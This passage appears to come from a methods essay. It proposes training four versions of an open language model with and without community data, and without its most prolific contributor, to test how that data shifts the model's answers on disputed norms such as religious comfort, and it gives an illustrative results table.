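A project that can train an open model could test its data directly. The procedure proposed below borrows Bhatia and colleagues' idea of classifying a model's stances before and after training, and adds the untested step of leaving out the most active contributor.

1. Write about 200 prompts on which speakers are likely to disagree, such as how to comfort a mourner or whether to lend a cousin money. Have local speakers put each prompt into the main language varieties, and keep all of them out of the training data.
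2. Train the same base model four times with the same settings. Version A gets no community data, but an equal amount of translated data in the same language. Version B gets all the community data. Version C gets everything except the most active contributor's data. Version D gets a random sample of the community data, the same size as C's.
3. Put every prompt to all four versions in each variety.
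4. Ask speakers to sort the answers by the norm they express, without telling them which version wrote which answer.
5. Show the answers to speakers who contributed nothing to the project, and ask which they would want to receive.

Version A needs the translated data because it might otherwise write the language badly, and judges could then reject its answers for their grammar. Version D is included because removing a prolific contributor also shrinks the dataset. If one person supplied 60 per cent of the data, Version C has only the other 40 per cent, and a change might result from the smaller dataset alone.

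Suppose the versions produce these results for prompts about comfort, with the answers in the standard variety:

| Version | Share of answers that offer religious comfort |
|---|---|
| A: translated data only | 30% |
| B: all community data | 50% |
| C: without the most active contributor | 35% |
| D: random sample the same size as C | 48% |

The community's data raised the share by 20 points. Removing data at random made almost no difference, but removing one person's data eliminated most of the increase. If all 200 prompts were about comfort and each version gave one answer per prompt, the margin of error for a difference would be about 10 points, so the 2-point gap between B and D could easily be due to chance. Training each version two or three times from different random starting points would also show how much the results vary between training runs.

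One person's influence is not always a problem. If about half of the outside judges want religious comfort, the prolific contributor moved the model closer to what other speakers want. If only a fifth do, the project should limit that person's share of the data or recruit more contributors, then retrain the model.

If A and B give much the same answers, the community's data may have taught the model the language without changing its norms. The project could then write more instruction data on disputed subjects, or check whether its candidate answers reflected different norms.

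The results may also vary by dialect, since Zhang and colleagues found that some models express different values in different languages. Suppose version B offers religious comfort in an eastern dialect and secular comfort in the standard form. The eastern contributors may have been more religious, and the model may have copied that real difference. Or the project may have had no eastern contributors, and the model may be repeating an association from web text. Judges from the eastern region can say whether they want those answers, and comparing B with A would show whether the difference appears without the community's data.

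The choice of judges matters as much as the choice of prompts. The judges should include people from groups that the project failed to recruit, and someone other than the original organisers should invite them. Each judge should say which answer they would want themselves, rather than which is typical of their community. If 40 judges each have a settled view on religious comfort, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points, and showing them more prompts would not reduce it.

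A language model could do the sorting in step 4 more cheaply. But GPT-4o's 92 per cent agreement with researchers was for English, so speakers would have to check a sample of its sorting in each variety before trusting it with Hula or Igala.

Training four versions of a small model need not take much compute. Ali et al. and Liang et al. both used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Results from a small model may not hold for a larger one, or for one trained on a mixture like Aya's, in which millions of translated examples shape the model alongside the community's data.

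If a company does the training, the community can still run steps 3 to 5 on the finished model. That would show whether speakers want its answers, but not whose data produced them. Before handing over its data, the community could ask the company to train one version with the data and one without, and to let speakers compare them.
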